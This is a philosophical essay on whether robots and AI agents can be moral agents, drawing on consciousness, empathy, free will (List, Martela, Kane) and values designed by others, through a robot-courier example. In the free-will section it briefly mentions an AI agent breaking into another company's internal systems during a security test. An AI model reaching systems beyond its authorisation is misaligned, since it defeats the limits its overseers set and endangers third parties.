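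She makes three objections to Rodogno's comparison. First, it sets the standard too high, since it would be odd to say that the blind woman has no concept of red just because she misses a few inferences. Second, the blind woman could learn many of those inferences, for instance that blue calms people, or guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Third, Rodogno shouldn't assume that a machine without emotions would misuse the concept of wrongness, since that is an open question.

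These objections are fair, but the comparison may favour the robot too much. Light has a frequency, which the blind woman's device can measure even for objects that no sighted person has seen. No instrument can measure wrongness this way. If version B learned which acts are wrong only by recording which acts make people angry, it could not judge a new case until people had reacted. To do better, it would have to reason from facts such as who was hurt or deceived, and from what it already knew about why those facts matter. Semler thinks it could, but Rodogno can reply that we learn why such facts matter partly through guilt and anger.

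The next requirement is responding to moral reasons, which for Semler means noticing them, counting them as reasons and adjusting one's decisions to them. Semler says that a being without consciousness acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of the reason. But people often do the right thing without such a feeling. A teacher may mark the last essay as carefully as the first because that is fair, even though all she feels by then is tired. Feelings help us notice moral problems quickly, and a robot would need a substitute for that, but feelings can also mislead us. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because machines don't get frightened or frustrated.

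Hume's point about motivation helps Véliz less than it first seems to. Many modern followers of Hume agree that belief needs desire to motivate action, but they define desire by its role in producing action, not by how it feels. On their view, an unfelt desire could supply the motivation. Semler adds that a being that got no pleasure from getting its own way might care less about its own interests than we do about ours, and have more desires about other people's interests.

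Véliz considers a similar suggestion, that advanced AI systems will have drives, and answers that this is only a manner of speaking, because such a system is doing what people designed it to do. That seems right about a chess program, which does not evaluate whether chess is worth playing, but less obviously right about a system that could examine its own aims and give some of them up.

### What a zombie could understand

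Understanding is the hardest case for Semler. Hills lists six abilities, such as explaining why an act is right or drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, without mentioning feeling. Still, many people will think that someone who has never been hurt can't really understand how bad it is to hurt someone.

Semler replies that our own experiences often contribute less to moral understanding than we suppose. If Mel, who has been sad, told a friend with severe depression that she therefore understood it, the friend could reasonably object. A man who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally, and we wouldn't excuse him if he said he couldn't. We also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler quotes Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than "what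 exactly the hurt feels like".

Semler admits that Mel and the others have all felt something, so she also imagines a zombie, a being that has never felt anything, and supposes that it has harmed someone. The zombie knows that it did wrong. It can explain why it did it and why that was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of how it feels to be harmed. Semler sees no clear reason why this should stop us from holding the zombie responsible.

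Whether this is convincing may depend on what one already believes. Gudmunsen makes this complaint about using zombies to argue that moral agents must be conscious. People once thought that fire needed a substance called phlogiston. If someone who believed this heard that only one of two fireplaces contained phlogiston, he would feel sure that only that one could have a fire in it, but his confidence wouldn't be evidence for the theory. Likewise, anyone who already thinks that moral agents must be conscious will feel sure that a zombie isn't one. The complaint applies equally to someone who finds it obvious that Semler's zombie is responsible.

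Zombies may also be impossible. Gudmunsen notes that materialists who think consciousness reduces to physical facts consider the idea incoherent. If they are right, anything physically identical to a remorseful person would also feel remorse. A robot could still produce the same apology without feeling anything, but it wouldn't be a physical copy of a person, so we couldn't assume it understood what it was apologising for.

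Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also says that she may only have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents. They would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain helps anyone understand the rest of morality.

Véliz could answer the question about pain this way. A being without feelings could rank pains by how much people would give up to avoid them, and it would correctly put a toothache above a paper cut. It could also rank plants by how quickly they wilt, and it would have to know that the ranking of pains matters morally in a way that the ranking of plants doesn't. Anyone who has had a toothache has some idea why, but the zombie might only be taking our word for it, as Eleanor took her friend's word about meat.

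The question about the rest of morality is harder for Véliz. Suppose a man reads his sister's diary, and she never finds out. It isn't clear how remembering a toothache would help him see why that was wrong. Véliz could say that he needs to have felt embarrassed or betrayed, but he might also work it out from knowing that his sister wrote the diary for herself and trusted him to leave it alone.

Semler also expects resistance from philosophers who base responsibility on emotion. In P. F. Strawson's account, holding people responsible involves attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. When we resent what someone did, we usually want them to feel sorry, as well as to admit the wrong and pay compensation. The zombie can't feel sorry, so its apology lacks something even if its reasoning is perfect. Semler suggests that these philosophers might welcome her argument. If a zombie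 can reason and understand as well as we can, but resenting it still seems pointless, that may be a sign that responsibility takes more than reasoning and understanding.

### Psychopathy and autism

Both sides have drawn evidence about how feeling affects moral judgement from psychopaths and autistic people. In 2002, Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and make moral judgements, so a moral agent doesn't need empathy. In 2014, Elisa Aaltola reached a different conclusion by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person is feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. Semler cites research that contrasts the two groups as follows. The last row adds a robot without consciousness.

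| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | High | Low |
| Autistic people | Low | High |
| Robot without consciousness | Possibly high | None |

The rows about people are broad generalisations, and individuals vary widely. If they are roughly right, autistic people have trouble with reading other people's feelings but not with sharing them, so Kennett's example doesn't show that a moral agent can do without empathy altogether. Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is the kind a moral agent needs. That would exclude any robot without consciousness, because it couldn't share a feeling without having one.

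Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Some have unusually high IQs, but they show no real remorse or sympathy. She says they can report what other people think is wrong without any conviction of their own, and she agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they aren't full moral agents. On this view, sentience isn't enough either, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz claims only that it is necessary, because nobody could have moral emotions such as guilt without it.

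Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that people who are insensitive to their own pain may become insensitive to other people's. The evidence shows only a correlation. If feeling little pain were enough to make someone callous, people born unable to feel physical pain ought to be extremely callous, and she gives no evidence that they are.

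Semler offers two other explanations of why psychopaths behave as they do. They may understand that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they have trouble governing themselves rationally, not because they lack affective empathy.

Each side can claim this evidence because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once. A psychopath who cheats someone may not understand that it is wrong, may understand but want the money more, or may have poor self-control. Someone who lacked only affective empathy would be a better test, but even he would have other feelings, so we can't learn from any human case what a being that had never felt anything could understand. A robot might also lack sympathy without having a psychopath's appetite for money and excitement, so it wouldn't necessarily behave like one.

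### Knowing who is conscious

There is another argument against requiring consciousness, which doesn't depend on what consciousness contributes to moral thinking. Gudmunsen calls it the Epistemic Challenge and states it roughly as follows:

1. We don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If we don't know this, we can't take it into account when we decide who is a moral agent.
3. If we can't take it into account, consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency.
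4. So consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen admits that this version fails, because we do know that other people are conscious. They have the same kind of brain and behave much as we do, and it would be bizarre to think that only one person in the world had experiences. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans. Experts disagree about whether fish feel pain, and we would be even less sure about a "sentient" cloud of gas like the one in *Star Trek*. The revised conclusion is that non-humans do not need to be conscious to be moral agents.

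Himma, whom Gudmunsen quotes, replies to both versions that if moral agents have to be conscious and we can't tell whether a robot is, it follows only that we can't tell whether it is a moral agent. Leonard Dung makes a similar point about moral patients. In the same way, water would be H₂O even if we couldn't test most things for their chemical structure.

Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O and half is a different compound, XYZ, and nobody can ever tell them apart. When people there talk about "water", they must mean both liquids, because nothing in their lives connects the word with only one of them. Likewise, if we could never know whether anyone else was conscious, "moral agent" couldn't mean something that has to be conscious.

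This may be right about the imaginary planet, but Gudmunsen has already granted that we know other humans are conscious. We can therefore learn what consciousness is from people and then wonder whether a robot has it. Gudmunsen objects that a condition we can check only in humans is unfairly biased towards them, but the condition is the same for everyone. A pension that starts at 65 also starts at 65 for a woman who has lost her birth certificate, though it would be unfair to assume she was too young because she couldn't prove her age. Gudmunsen is right to warn that wrongly excluding others has done harm in the past, which is a reason to be careful about robots but doesn't justify dropping the condition.

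Gudmunsen also appeals to David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, who think there may be no fact about whether many animals are conscious. In humans, conscious states occur together with certain brain activity and certain mental functions. An octopus might have the functions without that kind of brain activity, and our concept of consciousness doesn't settle whether the functions would be enough to make it conscious. The same could be true of a robot. As Gudmunsen acknowledges, this argument depends on a disputed materialist theory. Even if the theory is correct, moral agents might still have to be conscious, in which case there may be no definite answer to whether some robots are moral agents. Jonathan Birch reaches a similar conclusion about the moral status of some animals.

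### Agents that nobody can wrong

According to Formosa and colleagues, if a moral agent doesn't have to be conscious, there could be a robot that can do wrong but can't be wronged. They think a machine without consciousness might be a moral agent in a limited sense if it could identify moral considerations, weigh them and make well-grounded decisions in a wide enough range of new cases. But a moral patient, which is something that can be wronged, must be conscious, because it must be able to register that its interests have gone well or badly. They don't think it needs pleasant or unpleasant feelings, because a "Vulcan" without them could still be consciously aware that someone had frustrated its interests.

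Such a robot could do wrong but couldn't be wronged, the reverse of the bear that steals food from campers. Himma writes that moral agents are usually, "if not always", moral patients, and Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea of an agent that isn't a patient as "utterly unrealistic". Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency didn't require consciousness, but they don't claim to have proved these philosophers wrong. They say that their view of moral patients needs more defence, since it may run into problems with cases like ecosystems. Semler notes in her thesis that some philosophers think a being without consciousness can have moral status, and that some Kantians think a moral agent must also be a moral patient.

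The combination would have strange consequences. A human courier may sometimes put her own interests first, but Semler argues that a robot of this kind would have no interests that counted morally. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect a human from even a minor violation of rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. The patient would have a complaint against the robot if it broke a promise to her, but the robot would have none against her if she broke a promise to it.

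The robot could still object when somebody cheated the cyclist, so it could take part in making moral demands, though only for others. Someone who thinks that children learn what a wrong is partly by being wronged will doubt that such a robot could understand the demands it made.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, uses the name Indifference for the view that if a robot were a moral agent, we should let it make any moral decision that we would leave to a human. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and moral judgement, we have no reason to prefer one as the decision-maker, so preferring a human doctor to an equally good robot might look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

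Semler rejects Indifference because human moral agents differ in two ways from artificial ones without consciousness. Humans are moral patients, and she assumes that these robots would not be. Humans also feel emotions, while the robots would have at most states that work like emotions. She thinks these differences matter for some decisions but not others.

The thesis illustrates this with two cases. A woman whose car has broken down asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is ill. Semler thinks a robot mechanic would do, since the woman only needs someone to repair the car and weigh her request fairly. In the other case, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler would insist on a human commander, because soldiers and their commander should trust each other and feel solidarity, and the commander should feel how serious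 the decision is and have to live with it.

One objection is that people already have relationships with machines. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, say they love it. Semler doesn't doubt their feelings but denies that the relationship is genuine, just as a romance isn't genuine if one partner is only pretending. She accepts that a chatbot may still help a lonely person.

Another objection is that a robot might not need feelings to take responsibility properly. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can do everything that guilt does in a person. It can come to believe that it is responsible, make amends and change whatever led to the harm. Semler agrees and thinks this supports the claim that agents without consciousness can be responsible. But after an oil spill, people also want somebody to feel terrible about it, which the corporation itself can't do.

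For similar reasons, she would keep robots off juries. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and a robot could never be in the defendant's position because blame and punishment wouldn't mean the same to it. Doctors are a mixed case, since a single screening appointment may require only medical skill and moral judgement, but a patient with a long illness may want a doctor who cares how it turns out.

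Semler's comparisons assume that the human and the robot are equally competent. If a robot commander lost half as many soldiers as a human one, many soldiers might prefer it, however little it felt for them, and her argument doesn't settle how many lives a commander's feelings are worth. Her argument also applies to some humans: a psychopath who felt nothing for his soldiers and no guilt about their deaths would be a bad choice of commander, even if he judged the risks perfectly. This supports Semler's claim that she isn't simply favouring her own species.

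## Can a machine that runs a program choose freely?

A common argument that robots don't make choices is that a robot only does what its program makes it do. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its AI agents had got into the internal systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. An editorial in The National, *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026), treats the incident as an example of systems behaving exactly as people designed them to.

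The objection is false of many machines if it means that they do only what their designers had in mind. The programmers of a chess computer often can't predict its moves, and most of them would lose to it. The objection is true if it means that everything a machine does follows from its program, data and inputs. According to *AI doesn't have free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI's output depends entirely on its inputs, the numbers it learned in training and any random numbers it uses. When version B of the courier reached the cyclist, it could do only one thing next, given its software, memory and camera images, so it is hard to see how it had a choice.

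### The same objection applied to people

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. We don't know whether determinism is true, and many physicists think that quantum events involve real chance. But if it is true, a human courier is in the same position as the robot. *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* (Yuan, 2026) traces someone's choice of coffee at breakfast back to her dependence on caffeine, the brain chemistry behind it, the parents she got that chemistry from, and so on to the birth of the solar system.

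The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of this worry, which philosophers call the consequence argument. Applied to a human courier who stops for the cyclist, it goes roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together guarantee that she stops.
2. Nobody has any control over the distant past or the laws of nature.
3. Nobody has any control over what follows from things that nobody controls.
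4. So if determinism is true, she has no control over whether she stops.

The objection to robots is the argument about people with a program in place of the laws of nature. Anyone who thinks the objection succeeds must say what is wrong with the argument about people, or accept that people may not choose freely either. Patrick Stokes, in New Philosopher's *Ex machina*, thinks this is the truly scary part of AI. One difference is that somebody wrote the robot's program, but that is an objection to having a designer, and it would apply equally to a designed robot whose circuits worked largely by chance.

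Philosophers respond to the argument in three main ways. Compatibilists think people can act freely even if determinism is true. Libertarians about free will think people do act freely, so determinism must be false. Free-will sceptics think nobody has free will, at least not the kind that would make people deserve blame. In a recent survey of professional philosophers, almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

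On a simple compatibilist view, an act is free if the agent's own thoughts and wishes produce it and no one forces her. Kant thought this was not enough. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he compared it to the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. For Kant, a being moved by ideas is no freer than a machine moved by matter if earlier events settle which ideas come next. He believed people have a further kind of freedom, which nothing earlier in time determines.

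### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine could have free will even if its algorithms are deterministic. His account has three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the machine can act in a goal-directed way, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

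List takes these conditions from the way we judge people. A man who plans a burglary normally meets all three, but a man who breaks a window while sleepwalking doesn't. No judge asks whether the burglar could have broken the laws of nature, or whether he controlled everything that formed his character.

Some compatibilists drop the second condition. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's account, gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told the church authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thinks that Luther acted freely even if he really couldn't have done anything else. List replies that Luther could have done something else, but he would have had to abandon his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

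To find out whether a machine meets the conditions, List asks what best explains its behaviour. As in his argument about companies, he treats the success of explaining something as an agent only as evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes writes as if being an agent consists in being easy to predict as one.

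Version B seems to have beliefs and desires in List's sense, since it represents the cyclist as hurt and ranks helping her above arriving on time. A critic could object that a system built on a language model only produces likely words, without stable beliefs behind them. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List answers that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened.

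According to List, anyone who gives this kind of explanation also assumes that the second condition holds. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them against her goals, and picked one on that basis. If we explain version B's stop by what it believed and wanted, we also assume that it could have driven on. People usually ask about machines in terms of alternatives too. After an accident, investigators want to know why a self-driving car kept going *rather than* stopping.

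For the third condition, List uses a two-part test. Version B's intention to stop made the difference if the robot wouldn't have stopped without it, and would still have stopped with it in slightly different circumstances. The exact electrical state of the robot's chips usually fails the first part because it is too specific. If one irrelevant bit of memory had been different, the robot would have been in another electrical state but would still have stopped. The intention therefore explains the stop better than the electrical state does, even though the intention exists only because the chips are in some such state.

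### How one machine can have two possible futures

The hardest condition for a deterministic machine is the second. List's solution depends on the fact that we can describe the same machine in more or less detail. Suppose that the patient needs the medicine fairly soon, so version B faces a close decision. It gives a number to the cyclist's need and another to the harm of a delay, and it stops if the first number is larger. Here are two states it might be in:

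| | Cyclist's need | Harm of a delay | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7312 | 0.7310 | Stops |
| State 2 | 0.7308 | 0.7310 | Drives on |

The program is deterministic, so each state can lead to only one action. But both states count as "deliberating about the cyclist". In both, the robot believes that she is hurt and that the patient is waiting, wants to help them both, and has not yet decided. If we describe the robot only in these terms, both futures are possible.

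Let *f* be the rule that takes each detailed state of the machine to the next, and let *g* take each detailed state to its description in terms of beliefs, goals and actions. Then *g*(State 1) = *g*(State 2), but *g*(*f*(State 1)) ≠ *g*(*f*(State 2)). The rule *f* is deterministic, but no deterministic rule could predict what the robot will do from the description that *g* gives. List argues that free will depends on what is possible at the level of *g*, because choices exist only at that level. An engineer's list of binary operations doesn't include options, so it can't show that the robot lacks them.

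In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List describes human free will as a higher-level phenomenon that doesn't conflict with deterministic laws of nature. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing List on the podcast Mindscape, says he was free to choose his guest at the level of human agents but not at the level of particles. List thinks that if version B has free will, it belongs to the whole system and not to the computer inside it, just as a woman has free will but her brain doesn't.

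This can look like a trick. If we say only that a pack of cards is "shuffled", the top card could be an ace or a king, although the order of the cards has already settled which it is. Nobody thinks the pack has a choice. List can reply that the pack isn't an agent, so it fails his first condition. But an incompatibilist will say that the robot is like the pack in the way that matters, because if it was in State 1, it was going to stop, and leaving the decimals out of our description didn't give it another option.

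List would answer that this assumes the most detailed description determines what an agent can do, which we don't assume elsewhere. We don't examine the neurons of a woman in her kitchen before saying that she can make either tea or coffee. We do talk this way, but an incompatibilist may think we do so only because we don't know what her neurons are about to do. I don't think the example of the two states can settle this, because it shows that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, but not which level matters for freedom.

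The example also raises a problem about control. The difference between 0.7312 and 0.7308 might come from a reflection in the camera lens, in which case the robot stopped because of something it would never have counted as a reason. Now suppose the patient is dying, so the decision isn't close. Perhaps every state in which the robot is deliberating about that situation would lead it to drive on, so there would be only one possible future even at the higher level. It would be strange if version B had a choice when a reflection determined what it did, but not when it had an excellent reason.

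List's treatment of Luther suggests he would say that, in the case of the dying patient, the robot could have stopped, but only by acting against what it cared about most. This seems right, but it makes the two states less important. Stopping was an option because the robot considered it and would have done it if it had judged the needs differently, whether or not a tiny change in its memory would also have made it stop.

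### Martela's two agents

In a 2025 article, Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, applies List's conditions to two agents built on large language models. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract. Voyager is a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Spitenik is an assassin drone that Martela made up. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as having the cognitive function of today's unmanned aircraft.

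Such agents combine a language model with memory and with components for planning and acting. The agent sets itself a goal, breaks it into steps, tries them and revises its plan when something goes wrong. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* explains that Voyager also builds a library of skills by experimenting, which it can reuse in later tasks.

Martela judged both agents by asking what we have to assume to understand and predict their behaviour. Suppose that Voyager gathers wood, builds a workbench and then makes a pickaxe. For the first condition, we can make sense of this sequence by assuming that its goal was to make a pickaxe. For the second, it could have chased a sheep or dug a hole instead, and we want to know why it gathered wood. For the third, its plan seems to guide what it does, since it would have acted differently if it had planned to build a house.

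Martela concluded that assuming goals, alternatives and guiding intentions is the only viable way to explain either agent, and that both have what he calls functional free will. He doesn't conclude that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List agrees with most of this but rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound inferior. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

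Martela thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models. His two cases give this limited support, because one is fictional and does whatever he imagines it doing. Voyager is better evidence, partly because we can test the third condition directly. Its developers could replace the plan "make a pickaxe" with "build a house" and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

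Looking only from the outside can also mislead us. To predict where a remote-controlled car weaving between pedestrians would go next, we would have to assume goals, options and intentions. We would be right to assume them, but they would belong to the person holding the controls. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we have to consider both how a system behaves and how it works inside before we call it an agent. List's account can accommodate this more easily than Martela's because it treats the need for such assumptions only as evidence of free will, and opening the machine can show that the evidence was misleading.

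### Does this make free will too cheap?

List doesn't want to say that a chess computer or a thermostat has free will. We can describe the computer as considering the legal moves, evaluating them and picking the best, which sounds like a choice. We can even say that a thermostat "believes" a room is cold and "wants" it to be warmer. But List thinks we should call something a chooser only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. We can explain a thermostat more simply as a switch that responds to temperature. List says we can also treat the chess computer as a mechanism with a rule that determines each board position from the one before.

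This works for the thermostat but not so well for the chess computer. Chess has far too many possible positions to write out, so the only practical way to state the rule is that the computer picks the move with the highest value. List admits in a footnote that one could argue this rule still involves the idea of choice. A grandmaster can also predict a strong program's moves much better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by studying its code. By List's own test, then, the chess computer may have some free will.

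He could accept this, because he thinks free will comes in degrees. A chess computer would have very little free will, since its options are all chess moves and it has one goal. Version A of the courier would have none, because its rule about people on the ground fully explains why it stops. Version B would have more than the chess computer, since it can respond to many kinds of need. This ranking seems sensible, but "free will" then covers some things that most people would never call free.

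List's test also seems to depend on how much we understand. He says we may treat an AI system as a chooser if it is so complex that other explanations are not practically feasible. Suppose engineers find a simple mechanical explanation of version B next year. It would be absurd to say that their discovery took away the robot's free will. List can avoid this by saying we were wrong about the robot all along, but then our present judgments about complex machines are much less secure than they look.

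Another worry is that most machines wait for instructions. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see what they do as a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. List replies that a system might choose freely while it is active and do nothing the rest of the time, like an animal that hibernates. The courier is a good example for List's reply, because a dispatcher told it to deliver the medicine but nobody told it to stop for the cyclist.

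### Randomness and unpredictability

If the trouble with robots is that their programs are deterministic, engineers could try to solve it by adding chance. Many chatbots already calculate how likely each possible next word is and then pick one by a weighted random draw. Software often gets its "random" numbers from a deterministic formula, so the draw may not involve real chance, but a designer could use a physical source such as radioactive decay instead.

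Suppose version B consulted such a source and drove past one injured cyclist in ten. It would then have two possible futures even at the most detailed level of description. But it would have no more control over what it did than before, and arguably less, because the only explanation for leaving a particular cyclist in the road would be that an atom had decayed.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a machine's choices free either. The weather is hard to predict, but it doesn't choose anything. List dislikes alcohol and never orders it in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still chooses his drink. If version B is good at responding to need, people who know it well should find it fairly predictable too.

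A libertarian can agree that chance alone is useless and still think a free choice needs it in the right place. Robert Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane thinks she is trying to make both choices at once, and that her brain may leave it undetermined which effort will succeed. Whichever one succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do and had reasons to do. Kane calls such choices self-forming, because people partly form their own characters by making them.

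The businesswoman's situation is very similar to the courier's. If engineers put a source of real chance in the part of version B that weighs the two needs, the robot might seem to meet Kane's description. But a random draw that breaks a tie between two numbers isn't obviously the same as two efforts of will. Critics have long said that the businesswoman's choice is also a matter of luck. If they are right, libertarians haven't explained human freedom, and we can't fault the robot for lacking it.

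Other opponents of compatibilism would deny that the robot is free even if chance played a part in its choices. Hanna (2024), in *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism*, thinks that free agents are conscious living animals that begin their actions spontaneously. On this view, no change to the robot's program would make it free, because none would make it alive. List treats free will as separate from consciousness, so he would want an argument that acting on beliefs and goals requires a living or feeling body.

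### A critique of List

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List confuses free will with functional autonomy. They distinguish three levels. A system with functional autonomy pursues its goals flexibly without real-time human intervention. One with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. A morally responsible system can, in addition, respond to norms and reflect on its reasons. The philosophers put self-driving cars and current language models at the first level, and say that List's conditions describe only that level.

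This criticism isn't quite fair to List, whose conditions for free will are harder to meet than the engineer's idea of autonomy. He denies that a thermostat has free will, even though it works all winter without human input. His third condition requires that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions be what makes the difference to its actions, so the critics are also wrong to say that he treats beliefs and goals as merely convenient descriptions that don't cause anything.

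Their point about goals is better. An agent could meet List's three conditions by choosing how to pursue an aim, even if it could never question the aim itself. Voyager can decide to make a pickaxe, but its developers decided that it should explore and make discoveries, and it can't give that up to garden. A human courier can come to think that her job is pointless and leave it. If free will includes the ability to question and abandon one's goals, meeting List's conditions isn't enough. He could reply that this ability is part of personal autonomy, not free will, and that people exercise free will in thousands of small choices, such as ordering soup instead of salad, without examining their deepest values.

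The critics think that an agent could revise its goals in this way only if it was conscious and could feel emotions such as guilt and pride, because otherwise nothing would matter to it. That claim needs the same defence as any other claim that moral agents must be conscious. The critics also cite experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. These experiments are evidence of how people use the words "free will", but people might be wrong about what freedom requires.

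*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* draws on Kane to add that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, whereas a robot's ends come from its developers. List dismisses the demand that people control everything that shaped them, because nobody could meet it. But Kane requires only that some of our own undetermined choices helped to make us who we are. List therefore still has to answer Kane on where an agent's goals come from, which is a question about design and upbringing more than about programs.

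### Is free will enough for moral responsibility?

The critics also worry that a company could escape blame by saying that its system decided freely. But List thinks that free will is necessary for moral responsibility, not sufficient. He thinks that chimpanzees and other great apes probably have free will, since they act on goals, choose between options and control what they do. They largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so we don't hold them responsible as we do adult humans.

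Martela agrees, and doesn't think a machine's free will removes its makers' responsibility. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. We can blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner should have trained it or kept it away from children. We can likewise blame the drone, but he says its developer is still mainly responsible.

There is disagreement about what else a free machine would need. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, and that we can test for such commitments. This requirement would separate version B from a chess computer, which might have a little free will but has no commitment to treating its opponent well, and from a courier that weighed people's needs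 today but would stop as soon as helping lowered its ratings.

A free-will sceptic would say that none of this could make a robot deserve blame, because nothing could make a person deserve it either. The sceptic can accept that people deliberate and that their decisions affect what they do, so List's argument that we can't explain human behaviour without choices doesn't refute the sceptic's view. It shows at most that there are choices, not that anyone deserves to suffer for a bad one. But if the sceptic is right, the robot's program doesn't set it apart from people, because the human courier who drives past the cyclist doesn't deserve blame either.

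## Does being designed by others remove responsibility?

Even if a programmed machine can choose freely, version B of the courier differs from a human courier because engineers decided what it would care about. If they deliberately built a robot that stops for injured people, its choice to stop may seem to be theirs. Philosophers explore this idea with design cases, which are thought experiments about an agent whose character someone else designed.

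Hakli and Mäkelä raise the objection against robots. They suppose that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They think even this robot might not be a moral agent, because it matters how the robot came to have these abilities.

### Ann and Beth

The argument relies on a story the philosopher Alfred Mele told in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about carefully over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves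 it. If she asks herself whether this is a good way to live, she gives the answer Ann would give.

Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Their minds are now alike in every relevant way, so the difference must lie in their pasts. He concludes that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to have its values.

Beth's case differs from a robot's because the dean's team destroyed the values she had before, whereas version B had no earlier values. Part of what troubles us is surely that the old Beth would have hated what they did to her. But Mele thinks there can be a problem even without an earlier self. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values that it can't get rid of. The agent had no control over its own mind for the devil to override, but Mele still regards its values as compelled. He extends this to an agent whose values somebody engineers after it comes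 into existence but before it can control its mental life. A robot in training seems to fit that description.

### Values that an agent cannot shed

An agent sheds a value if it gets rid of the value or greatly weakens it. Mele calls a value practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents it from voluntarily creating conditions in which it could shed the value. A gambler may be unable to stop loving casinos by deciding to, but his love of them is sheddable if he can bring himself to see a therapist and a year of therapy would greatly weaken it. If the brainwashers were thorough, Beth's devotion to philosophy is practically unsheddable, because she would never take any step toward weakening it.

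Mele says that an agent does not hold a value authentically if the value is compelled and the agent did not arrange the compulsion. A value can be compelled only if the agent cannot shed it. If a woman pays a hypnotist to make her permanently devoted to exercise, the devotion may still be her own because she arranged the compulsion.

However, a value isn't compelled just because its holder can't give it up. Most parents couldn't make themselves stop caring about their children, but we don't conclude that their love isn't their own. How the value arose must also matter.

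Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function, a rule for scoring results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that it tends to score higher. Suppose the courier earns 30 points for getting help to an injured person and loses 1 point for each minute a delivery is late, or 10 points a minute if the medicine is urgent. If helping the cyclist takes twelve minutes, stopping scores 30 − 12 = 18 points on an ordinary delivery and 30 − 120 = −90 points on an urgent one. With enough practice, the robot will learn to stop on the ordinary delivery and drive on with the urgent one. Nobody wrote a rule about either case, but the robot's makers chose the numbers that led it to act this way.

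The argument against robots then goes roughly as follows:

1. A robot with no basic goal would do nothing and would have no motive to learn, so its makers must give it one, such as a reward function to maximise.
2. That goal guides what the robot learns and how it later behaves.
3. The robot cannot shed the goal.
4. If others engineered a value into an agent, and the agent cannot shed it, the value is compelled.
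5. An agent is not autonomous in what it does because of compelled values.
6. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some extent.
7. So the robot is not morally responsible for what it does because of the goal its makers gave it.

On this argument, it makes no difference that a learning robot may surprise its makers, because all its learning serves a goal they chose.

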